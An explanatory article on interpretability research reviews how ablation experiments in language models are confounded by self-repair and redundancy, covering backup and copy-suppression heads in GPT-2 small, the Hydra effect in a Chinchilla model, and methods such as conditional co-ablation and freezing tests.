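# Self-repair and redundancy in language models, and what ablation can show about competing processes

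## What removing a part of a language model can measure

A language model stores information from its training data and also uses information in its prompt, and the two can conflict. Suppose someone writes in a prompt that the capital of Poland is London, then asks what the capital is. The model learned in training that it is Warsaw. It will usually answer with one of the two cities, and that answer has overridden the other.

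A common explanation of such an override is that one process in the network recalls the memorised fact, another copies the answer from the prompt, and the stronger one determines the output. To test this, researchers often find a part of the model that seems to make "Warsaw" more likely, remove it or scale it down, and run the prompt again. They conclude that the part belonged to a memory process responsible for "Warsaw" if the answer changes to "London", and that the part was not responsible if the answer stays the same. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) made this kind of argument in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They used the Poland prompt and rescaled single "memory heads" and "in-context heads" to steer the answer, though they note in a footnote that other heads may play the same role. The inference is still disputed, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026)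 cites later work in which such heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

Both conclusions assume that the rest of the model works as before when a part is removed. Often, however, later parts change their output and make up for much of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, note that several lines of research, including circuit discovery (the search for the small set of parts that carries out a task), infer what a part contributes from what happens without it. Self-repair can lead researchers who use this method to underestimate a part's importance and misdescribe its role. Most experiments on self-repair use small open models released between 2019 and 2024.

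### From a prompt to a score for each answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most are decoder-only transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this design as a stack of layers that act on one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Each vector starts as a learned entry for its token, and every layer adds to it through attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward network).

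An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head gives a weight to the current position and every earlier one, extracts information from the vectors at those positions, and adds a weighted mixture of it to the vector at the current position. Only attention heads move information between positions, so "London" in the opening sentence can affect the token after the question only if some head carries that information there. MLP layers work on one position at a time. They consist of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the vector and adds its own fixed output direction in proportion to that number.

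In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) use the term "residual stream" for the running total at each position, which is the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. The stream does no processing itself, and anything a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Heads in the same layer contribute independently, so a researcher can treat each head's output as a separate term. A "component" is anything with its own term in the sum: a head, a whole attention layer, an MLP layer or one neuron.

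After the last layer, the model rescales the stream (the final normalisation) and compares the result with one learned direction per vocabulary token. Each comparison gives a logit, the token's score before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The natural measure of an override is therefore the logit difference, here the logit of Warsaw minus the logit of London. Yu and colleagues used this measure to find their attention heads.

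Because the stream is a sum, each logit is nearly a sum too. Write $r$ for the final stream, $C_i$ for the output of component $i$, $w_t$ for the direction that belongs to token $t$, and $\sigma$ for the normalisation factor, a number that grows with the overall size of $r$. Then, leaving out constant terms,

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{w_t \cdot r}{\sigma} = \sum_i \frac{w_t \cdot C_i}{\sigma}.$$

The logit is not linear in the components' outputs because $\sigma$ depends on all of them, so removing one component changes the share of every other. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, hold $\sigma$ at its value from the undisturbed run, which makes the logit linear in those outputs. This leaves out the change in $\sigma$ that removing a component causes, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced part of self-repair to that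 change alone.

With $\sigma$ fixed, each term in the sum has a definite size in logits. The term for component $i$ is its direct effect on token $t$, which is the amount its own output adds to the token's logit when every other component is unchanged. A component can also matter without any direct effect. For example, the model may depend on a head that passes the name of the country to a later head, which then produces "Warsaw", even though the first head adds nothing to Warsaw's logit itself.

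### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output during a run, since something has to take its place in the sum. Li and Janson (2024) describe the common versions in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros, mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another prompt, drawn at random. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead uses "resample ablation" for a substitute taken from a paired prompt that differs in the detail under study, which Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation.

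A component's output on a prompt $x$ is the sum of its average across prompts, $\mu$, and a remainder specific to that prompt, $\delta(x)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Resample ablation replaces $\delta(x)$ with another prompt's remainder.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. If later layers have always received $\mu$ from a head, its absence is an unusual input. Resampling uses only values that the component really produces, but it adds noise, because one substitute prompt may happen to favour Warsaw and the next one London. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for this reason, and still saw large variation between them.

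Rescaling a head is closely related to ablating it. Yu and colleagues multiplied a head's internal values by a factor $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 leaves the head unchanged, setting it to 0 amounts to zero ablation, and a negative value reverses the head's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues generalise this by placing every intervention on one scale, which runs from a component's value on the present prompt to its value on an opposite prompt. The positions of zero, mean and resample ablation on that scale depend on the data.

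The substitute itself can also harm the model's performance. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt, from spoofing, in which the substitute gives later layers false or inconsistent information. To estimate how much spoofing matters, they searched for the constant substitute that does the least harm. They tested GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, the least harmful constant caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Li and Janson argue that the excess loss comes from spoofing, because all four substitutes remove the same information about the prompt.

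These figures come from one task in one small model, and "loss" here measures how far predictions depart from the model's original ones, not the change in one answer's logit. They are still a reason to be cautious when interpreting a changed answer. If the answer changes from Warsaw to London after zero ablation, the head may have been supporting Warsaw, or the zeros may have disrupted later layers.

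### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Spoofing makes ablation overstate a component's part in an answer, while self-repair makes ablation understate it. Researchers can measure self-repair by comparing the component's total effect with its direct effect, which McGrath and colleagues define in terms of causal inference. The total effect is how much the answer's logit changes when a researcher ablates the component and lets everything after it recompute. To measure the direct effect, the researcher resets all other components to their values in the original run, so that the change reaches the output only along the direct path from the ablated component.

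McGrath and colleagues report that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a component did less damage than its direct effect predicts. They had expected at least as much damage, because ablation removes the component's own contribution to the logit and also gives later components an input unlike those in training, which should make them work worse.

Rushing and Nanda turn the shortfall into a number for a single head:

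$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total effect, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct next token. They resample-ablate it, replacing its output with one from unrelated text. The replacement's direct effect on this token is close to zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is about −0.5. If nothing else in the model responded, the logit would fall by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so changes elsewhere in the model have restored three fifths of the head's direct effect.

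The same head could give other results. If the logit did not move at all, self-repair would be 0.5 and the head would look useless to anyone who measured only the output. If the logit rose by 0.1, self-repair would be 0.6, more than the head had contributed in the first place; Rushing and Nanda do find overcorrection of this sort on individual tokens. A fall of 0.7 would give −0.2. They class that case as downstream breakage, because the later components now perform worse. (For a head that lowers the answer's logit the signs reverse, and negative self-repair is the expected kind.)

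Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, apply the same calculation to groups of heads. They subtract the direct contribution lost from the damaged heads from the undamaged model's score to get a no-response baseline. Repair is the measured score minus this baseline. In one experiment on Pythia-410M, an open model from 2023, they rounded the weights of ten heads to 4-bit precision, with deliberately poor calibration, and used the logit difference between a right and a wrong name as the score. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the score fell by only 0.54, so repair was 1.16 logits.

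They then divide the repair into the reduced effect of heads that had been lowering the answer's logit, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and the change in the final normalisation. These parts sum exactly to the repair, because a logit can change only through a component's term in the sum or through $\sigma$.

Without such a division, different internal processes can give the same self-repair figure. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is an early component that passes on an input $u$, and $f$ is a later component. Ablating $x$ by setting it to zero leaves $y$ unchanged in two different cases. If $f$ always equals $-x$, then $y$ is 0 before and after the ablation. If $f$ is 0 while $x$ is intact and becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, then $y$ is $u$ before and after.

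In both versions, the total effect is zero and the formula gives a self-repair of $u$. But where $f$ equals $-x$, the early component $x$ never influenced the output because $f$ cancelled it, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. In the other version, $x$ supplied the entire output until it was ablated. If $x$ were a candidate memory head, it would have been producing the model's answer only in this second version, and ablating $x$ and measuring the change in $y$ could not show which version the model matched.

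### Redundancy without repair

Redundancy means that several parts of a model can do the same job. It can protect an answer even if the remaining parts don't change when one is removed. Suppose two heads each add 2 logits to Warsaw's lead over London and the rest of the model subtracts 1, so that Warsaw leads by 3. Removing either head reduces the lead to 1. The model still answers "Warsaw", even though the total effect of the removal equals the head's direct effect and self-repair is therefore zero.

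Self-repair requires a remaining part of the model to change its output after another part is removed. Suppose one head adds 2 logits to Warsaw's lead, a spare head adds nothing, and the rest of the model adds 1. When a researcher removes the working head, the spare head begins to add 2, so the lead is 3 both before and after. A study that records only which city the model names will get "Warsaw" every time, both in this case and in simple redundancy. Researchers need to measure the logit difference to distinguish the two.

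A spare head is also hard to spot in advance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) argues that measuring single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that is irrelevant to the task. Its method therefore ablates the main components first, then ranks the others by how much this increases the effect of ablating them.

McGrath and colleagues describe language models as having both redundancy and "actively self-repairing computations". The word "actively" should not suggest a purpose. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that the models were repairing themselves intentionally, but came to think that self-repair may be at least partly a by-product of other mechanisms.

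They also ask whether a head with a large direct effect that the rest of the model restores completely is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. They think self-repair does limited damage to circuit discovery, because circuit discovery only requires sorting components into those that matter and those that don't, a few components matter far more than the rest, and repair is usually partial. Ablation has to be more accurate to support the claim that memory beat context, because that claim compares the strength of two sets of components. Suppose a memory head and a context head each have a direct effect of 1 logit on their own answer, and later layers restore 60% of the first and 10% of the second. Ablation will then show total effects of 0.4 and 0.9 logits, so the context head will look more than twice as strong as the memory head even though their direct effects are equal.

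## Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented case of self-repair comes from a task where a model must choose between two names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this, then removed the three attention heads that seemed to supply the right name. The model still gave the right name almost as strongly as before. Rushing and Nanda date the discovery of self-repair in language models to this result.

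Both names appear in the prompt, so memory does not compete with context in this task. But the task has the same form as an override, because there are two candidate answers, some heads raise one of them, other heads lower it, and the logit difference determines the outcome. Researchers also know these heads well enough to notice when an ablation produces a misleading result.

### The name task and its circuit

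A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, because John is the giver. Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the subject's name, which later studies call the margin. The margin averaged 3.56 logits over 100,000 sentences, and GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the subject's in 99.3% of them.

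A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 heads do roughly this. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that information to make later heads attend less to "John". Near the end of the model, name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

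Wang and colleagues found the name movers by looking for heads with a large direct effect on the logits. They ran each sentence again with three unrelated names, took one head's output from that run, and substituted it on the head's direct path to the logits while holding every other head fixed. The substitution lowered the margin sharply for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, the second the head). On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the right name. They also copy whatever they attend to. When a name was passed through the weights of one of these heads, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

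The substitution raised the margin for heads 10.7 and 11.10, so in the intact model these two heads reduce the preference for "Mary". They also attend to the right name, but they write it with the opposite sign. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

### What happened when the name movers went

Most kinds of head in the circuit had several copies. To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed the three known ones together, and the margin fell by only 5%. They used mean ablation, taking the averages from sentences with three unrelated names, so the substitute kept the grammar of the sentence but lost the information about which name to give.

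Wang and colleagues then measured direct effects again in the model without its name movers. Several heads that had contributed little before now accounted for most of the direct effect favoring the correct name. The researchers labeled eight of these heads backup name movers. They included every head that had an effect above 2% and wasn't in one of the circuit's other groups, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

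The eight backup heads behaved in different ways before the removal. Four acted much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one preferred the subject's first mention, and one followed the subject's second mention. "Backup" therefore describes how these heads affected the margin on these sentences after one particular removal. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts, and note that redundancy is more likely to appear when someone studies a narrow slice of the training text. Heads that look interchangeable here may behave differently on other text. They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues later found self-repair in a model trained without it.

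An obvious way to validate a circuit is to ablate everything else and see whether the circuit still does the task. This check would not have revealed the backups. The full 26-head circuit came within 0.46 logits of the whole model's margin, and a simpler circuit with no backups and no negative name movers came within 0.1. So Wang and colleagues added a stricter test, which they call completeness. Write $F$ for the average margin, $M$ for the whole model and $C$ for the circuit. For every set of heads $K$ inside the circuit, the gap

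$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, which means that the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. If $K$ is the three name movers, the simpler circuit loses its source of the right name, while the whole model hardly changes. The 26-head circuit did well when $K$ was random or was one whole class of heads. But a search for the worst $K$ found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the original margin, so even the fullest account of this task leaves out something important about how the model responds to damage.

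### Copy suppression

The backups were not the only heads that changed. With the name movers gone, the negative name movers lowered "Mary" less than before, and head 10.7 even began to raise the margin. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained this by working out what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier parts of the model predict that a word already in the text will come next, here "love".
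2. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending to the place where "love" appeared.
3. The head's output then lowers the logit of "love", which helps a better continuation such as "war".

Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated which logits fall when the head attends to a given token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that fell most. They also deleted everything the head does except lowering the logits of tokens that the model was already predicting. If the head did nothing but copy suppression, the model's predictions should not change. They moved 23.1% as far as they did when mean ablation removed the head's entire direct effect, so copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of that effect.

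A suppressor of this kind produces self-repair without a backup component. When the name movers strongly promote "Mary", heads 10.7 and 11.10 cancel part of that prediction. Removing the name movers leaves much less to suppress, so these heads cancel less and the prediction of "Mary" partly recovers. The cancellation is erasure, as in the toy network where $f$ equals $-x$, and its reduction is called anti-erasure.

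To see how much of the compensation comes from this, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and recorded each later component's direct contribution to the margin before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). The share of component $c$ in the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum runs over all the components downstream. The two negative heads together account for 39%.

In the intact model, the name movers' output makes the backup heads attend less to the name, whereas it makes the negative heads attend more. Once the name movers are removed, the backups attend to "Mary" more and copy it more. The exact trigger for this change is unclear. McDougall and colleagues took the name movers' output that later heads receive and removed only the part that raises Mary's logit. Most of the backups hardly reacted, so the trigger must lie largely in the rest of the output.

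They found heads with the same behaviour in GPT-2 medium, and weaker examples in the Pythia models. They don't know why such heads form. One of their theories is that words in a text often recur, so early layers learn to copy them too readily and a later head learns to suppress this copying.

Copy suppression matters for overrides because a head that opposes the winning answer does not necessarily belong to a process that favours the other one. Head 10.7 lowers whatever the model is about to copy, so on the name task alone it appears to support "John". Suppose a model with such a head is given the false statement that the capital of Poland is London, and its earlier layers start to copy "London". The head would lower London's logit, and ablating it would raise London's logit relative to Warsaw's. A researcher could easily classify the head as a memory head, although it has no information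 about Poland.

### How much each group makes up

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, removed the same groups of heads separately and together. Let $\Delta(A)$ be the fall in the margin when group $A$ goes. The interaction between two groups is

$$I_{AB} = \Delta(A + B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B).$$

It is zero when the two effects simply add up, and positive when losing both groups costs more than the two separate losses suggest.

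On one sentence template, mean-ablating the three name movers lowered the margin by 0.463 logits, and mean-ablating the eight backups lowered it by 0.350. When Erramilli removed both groups at once, the margin fell by 1.869 logits, more than the 0.813 sum of the separate effects. The backups therefore contributed 0.350 logits with the name movers in place and about 1.4 without them.

The name movers interacted more strongly with the negative name movers than with the backups in all eight versions of the sentence, under both mean and zero ablation. Averaged over the eight versions, the margin fell by 0.304 logits without the name movers and rose by 2.270 without the two negative heads. If these effects were independent, removing both groups would raise the margin by 1.966, but Erramilli measured a rise of only 0.136. The negative heads therefore reduced the margin by 2.27 logits with the name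 movers intact, but by only 0.44 when the name movers were removed.

That result is not directly comparable with McDougall and colleagues' figure of 39% for the negative heads, though the two seem to conflict. McDougall and colleagues measured changes in direct effects, whereas Erramilli's ablations also let everything downstream respond, including the negative heads' response to the backups. The two studies also used different sentences and ablation methods. Neither number is an absolute share of the repair, and it would be rash to rank the two mechanisms from them.

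Erramilli's figures also show that ablation can rank components badly. Removing the two heads that oppose the right answer changes the margin more than seven times as much as removing the three name movers that supply it. Anyone who ranked the groups by the size of their total effect would conclude that the name movers play a minor part.

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, a preprint of July 2026, gives the fullest accounts of where the loss goes. The team behind it used zero ablation on one template, and added up the direct contributions of each group of heads to the margin:

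| Source | Intact model (logits) | Name movers removed (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The group totals don't sum exactly to the margin because MLP layers and the original token vectors also contribute. The name movers supply nearly the whole margin by direct effect, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28 logits. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, self-repair is −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24 logits, about 89% of the direct effect. The backups gained 1.11 logits, about half of the self-repair, and the other heads, which include the two negative name movers, gained 1.17.

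Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from ablating each group alone. A study that tested only one group at a time would have found each group modestly important and missed that the model needs at least one of them.

### A score for finding backups

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing the name movers and examining the remaining heads again. Conditional co-ablation generalizes this method. A researcher chooses a primary set $S$ of heads, here the three name movers, and ablates each head $u$ outside $S$ twice, once with $S$ intact and once with $S$ ablated.

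Write $z_M$ for the model's logits after ablation of the set $M$, and $z_0$ for the logits of the intact model. The two effects of $u$ are

$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}},$$

and the score is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ reduces a change in the logits of about 50,000 tokens to one number, without requiring anyone to specify which name is correct. For each prompt, it takes the variance of the logit change across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the intact model gives each token, and then averages over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit does not affect the result, and changes to likely tokens count more.

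A head scores about zero if it has little effect in either condition or the same effect in both. A dormant backup scores high, while a copy suppressor should tend to score low because it has less to suppress once the name movers are removed. The method therefore picks out only one of the two kinds of compensation in this task.

### Why the intact model can hide a backup

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that measuring each head in the intact model cannot always reveal a backup. The proof constructs a small example. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 once they are removed. Two other heads, $b$ and $n$, have activations $a_b$ and $a_n$, which are both 1 unless someone ablates them and sets them to 0. The logits are

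$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[\,q + (1 - q)\,a_b\,\right] w,$$

where $w$ is the contribution that raises the right answer. Head $n$ does not appear in the formula at all, so it is irrelevant.

When $q$ is 1, the bracket equals 1 for any value of $a_b$, so ablating $b$ changes nothing. Ablating $n$ also changes nothing. The gradient of the logits with respect to $a_b$ is $(1-q)\,w$, which is zero, as is the gradient with respect to $a_n$, and the two activations are equal. Any score that depends only on a head's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone is therefore the same for $b$ and $n$.

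Removing the primary heads sets $q$ to 0. The bracket becomes $a_b$, which is 1, so head $b$ supplies the whole of $w$ and the output is the same as before. Ablating $b$ as well removes $w$, while ablating $n$ still does nothing. The conditional score is therefore $\mathcal{E}(w) > 0$ for $b$ and 0 for $n$.

This proves that such a case can exist with a perfectly dormant head, but the real backups contribute 0.57 logits in the intact model. The proof also covers only measurements of one head's activation, gradient and ablation effect, so other evidence in the intact model might still identify a backup. In GPT-2 small, attention patterns do. The documented backups attend to the right name about six times as much as other heads do, and ranking heads by that attention alone finds the backups very well. But this ranking requires knowing in advance what a name mover attends to, and for a less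 familiar task, researchers may not know what to look for.

A second proof shows what the growth in a head's effect consists of. Let $\delta z_M = z_0 - z_M$ be the joint effect of ablating a set $M$. If the primary set is a single head $s$, then

$$\delta z_{u|s} - \delta z_u = \delta z_{\{u,s\}} - \delta z_u - \delta z_s.$$

This has the same form as Erramilli's interaction, applied to all the logits at once. For larger sets, define the interaction of a set $T$ as the part of its joint effect that no smaller combination of its members explains:

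$$I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |A|}\, \delta z_A.$$

The joint effect of any set $M$ is then the sum of $I_T$ over all its non-empty subsets. The conditional effect $\delta z_{u|S}$ equals $\delta z_{S \cup \{u\}} - \delta z_S$. Every interaction that does not involve $u$ occurs in both of these terms and cancels, which leaves only those that do involve $u$. One of them is the effect of $u$ on its own, $\delta z_u$. Writing it separately gives

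$$\delta z_{u|S} = \delta z_u + \sum_{R} I_{\{u\} \cup R},$$

where $R$ runs over every non-empty subset of $S$. The sum is the change in the head's effect.

With three name movers, the sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one interaction of all four heads. The method gets the total from two measurements per candidate head, without computing each term. But the total doesn't show which name mover a backup compensates for, and interactions in opposite directions can cancel.

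### Does the score find the known backups?

Excluding the three name movers, GPT-2 small has 141 heads, eight of which are documented backups. The team ranked all 141 by several methods and scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Guessing would give 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best of four importance measures on the intact model, a gradient-based estimate called AtP* GradDrop, reached 0.665, and ablating each head on its own gave 0.603.

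Most of the gain comes from comparing the two conditions. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, gave only 0.758, because heads that matter in both conditions fill the top of the list. Taking the same before-and-after difference with AtP* GradDrop raised its score from 0.665 to 0.938. Counting only the pairwise interactions gave 0.927, so the higher-order terms add little here. Holding every normalisation factor at its intact value raised the figure to 0.983, so the result does not depend on repair by normalisation either.

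An ROC-AUC of 0.941 is less decisive than it sounds because only eight of the 141 heads are documented backups. Four of those eight ranked in the top eight, and six ranked in the top 20. The other heads near the top may be false positives, or they may be backups that Wang and colleagues' cut-off excluded.

The test is also partly circular. Wang and colleagues identified the eight backup heads by removing the name movers, which favors a score that removes the same heads. A second list, built from the intact model alone, addresses this. It contains heads that attend to the right name and have weights that copy names, but contribute little to the margin. Three of its five heads were already on Wang and colleagues' list. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.983 on the second list, while ablating heads one at a time reached 0.444, slightly worse than guessing. With five heads the figures are rough,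 but the advantage clearly doesn't come only from how the original labels were made.

To test whether any damage of similar size would activate the same heads, the team tried 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much removing them reduced the margin, and in how far it shifted the output as a whole. With these sets as $S$, the score recovered the backups at about 0.40, which is below chance, compared with about 0.94 for the real name movers on the same prompts. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, and a general reaction to a disturbed model is an unlikely explanation.

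The response was also gradual. As the team scaled down the name movers' output in steps, the additional loss from ablating a backup rose steadily, from 0.047 logits at full output to 0.104 at zero. A backup that switches on after a failure would not necessarily respond gradually. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the heads they could test in this circuit are counterweights, which already oppose the name movers in the undamaged model.

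### Freezing the heads that respond

A head whose effect grows after a removal may still have nothing to do with the repair. The freezing test checks this directly. The team ablated the name movers and held a chosen group of heads at the outputs they had in the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the loss. If the margin then falls further, their response was propping it up. They froze the eight documented backups, and then the top eight heads from each of several rankings:

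| Frozen heads | Documented backups among them | Further fall in margin (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 8 | 0.57 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 |
| Effect after removal only | 1 | 0.03 |
| AtP* GradDrop on the intact model | 0 | 1.36 |
| Activity that varies with the name movers' | 3 | 1.97 |
| Random heads | 0.25 on average | 0.27 |

Both the documented backups and the heads that conditional co-ablation picks account for part of the repair. The figure for random heads varies considerably between runs (standard deviation 0.37), so the documented backups' 0.57 is less clearly above it than the averages suggest.

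Removing the name movers raised the backups' direct contribution by 1.11 logits. Freezing the backups cancels that rise but lowers the margin by only 0.57. This is probably because freezing them leaves less of "Mary" for the negative heads to suppress, so their suppression weakens further and offsets part of the loss. Self-repair can therefore shrink the measured effect of freezing heads, just as it shrinks the measured effect of ablating them.

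The largest losses in the table come from groups that contain few documented backups or none. Freezing blocks every kind of helpful response, including that of a negative name mover, which would go on suppressing "Mary" at full strength if held at its intact output. That probably explains some of these losses. The team treats a large loss as evidence that a group contributes to repair, and uses other tests to decide whether it is the missing backup group. In one test, they added the top eight heads to a circuit without backups and compared how the circuit and the whole model responded to losing the name movers. The gap between the two responses shrank from 0.47 to 0.24 logits. Adding Wang and colleagues' own heads instead left it at 0.30, and adding random heads left it at 0.50.

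Outside the documented backups, the evidence is weaker. The team repeated the freezing test one head at a time in twelve held-out experiments, then checked whether heads with higher scores accounted for more of the repair. The experiments covered name movers and S-inhibition heads on the name task, and two kinds of repetition-detecting head on sequences of random tokens. The rank correlation was positive in eleven of the twelve, but it averaged only +0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

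In all eight other models, from six families, completing a circuit with the heads the method chose worked better than completing it with random heads. In five of the eight, the method's choices also worked better than the heads next in line for the same role, which is a tougher comparison. For a memory head whose backups nobody has catalogued, a head's high score is a good reason to run a freezing test on it, but only weak evidence of the result.

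## The Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

In the name task, both possible answers are in the prompt. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied self-repair in cases where the answer has to come from training. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and ablated its layers one at a time. When they ablated an attention layer that promoted the answer, a later attention layer could partly compensate by contributing more to the answer. They came across this while trying to automate ablation studies and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when it lost one.

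### The prompts and the two measurements

The model has 32 layers and belongs to DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which the company has not released. The prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced for testing methods that edit a model's knowledge. Each record contains a subject, a relation, the true answer and a plausible false answer. McGrath and colleagues used only the subject and the relation, so their prompts don't contradict what the model learned in training.

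McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 of the 21,919 records that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) counts in CounterFact, and they don't explain how they chose them. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) report in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, correctly completes the same number of CounterFact prompts. They judged that 510 of those prompts probably rest on shallow heuristics, such as guessing a birthplace from the sound of a name. In another check, they flagged 365 as unlikely to have been memorised, because their subjects are obscure. If the two sets of prompts are the same, part of what McGrath and colleagues measured may be educated guessing.

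For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues took the model's top-ranked token and tracked its logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. They measured the direct and total effects of every attention and MLP layer at the last token position. To measure the total effect, they replaced a layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts, then averaged the 15 results. Mean ablation, by contrast, averages the outputs first and makes a single substitution.

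The total effect can easily be larger than the direct effect. Early layers in this model contribute almost nothing directly to the answer's logit, but ablating them does great damage because later layers build on their output. Surprisingly, the total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, even though the unfamiliar input from the ablation should have made later layers work worse. Except in the late layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated, so a layer's direct effect was a poor guide to the damage from ablating it.

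### Ablating attention layer 18

To find where the missing damage went, McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct effect before and after an ablation. In one example they ablated attention layer 18, which strongly promoted the model's answer:

1. They ran the prompt normally and recorded the direct effect of every layer.
2. They ran it again with layer 18's output at the last position replaced by its output on another prompt.
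3. They measured every direct effect again and repeated the substitution with the other prompts.

Information only flows forward through the layers, so nothing before layer 18 can change. Layer 18's own direct effect fell to about zero on average. Any other difference is a response by later layers.

After the ablation, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer than it had in the normal run, while the direct effects of the other later attention layers hardly changed. Many of the MLP layers had been lowering the answer's logit, and they now lowered it less. Both changes helped the logit recover.

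McGrath and colleagues call these examples "largely anecdotal", and the name "Hydra" suggests more than the examples show. The experiment ablated whole layers, so the extra contribution from layer 20 could come from one head or many. It is also unclear how much of layer 18's work layer 20 replaced. The later attention layers may have stayed the same because they don't use layer 18's output, or because layer 20 supplied the same information in time for them to use it. McGrath and colleagues note that one would have to ablate several layers together to distinguish these cases.

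Layer 20 could have replaced the answer by retrieving "baseball" from the vector for "Honus Wagner", which stays intact when layer 18's output is replaced at the last position. Saynova and colleagues summarise earlier work which found that MLP layers add facts about a subject to the vector at the subject's position, and that attention later carries the relevant fact to the last position. McGrath and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their ablations at the last position leave the model's processing of the subject untouched, so they provide more evidence about how the model retrieves a fact than about where it stores it.

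### Erasure and self-repair in a toy network

The toy network described earlier, $y = x + f$, shows why it matters whether a later layer adds more or cancels less. Under erasure, $f$ equals $-x$. Under self-repair, $f$ is 0 while $x$ equals the input $u$, and becomes $u$ otherwise. If $u$ is 2 and a researcher ablates $x$ by setting it to 0, the two functions give these values:

| Function | Run | $x$ | $f$ | $y$ |
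|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Normal | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure | Ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | Normal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-repair | Ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |

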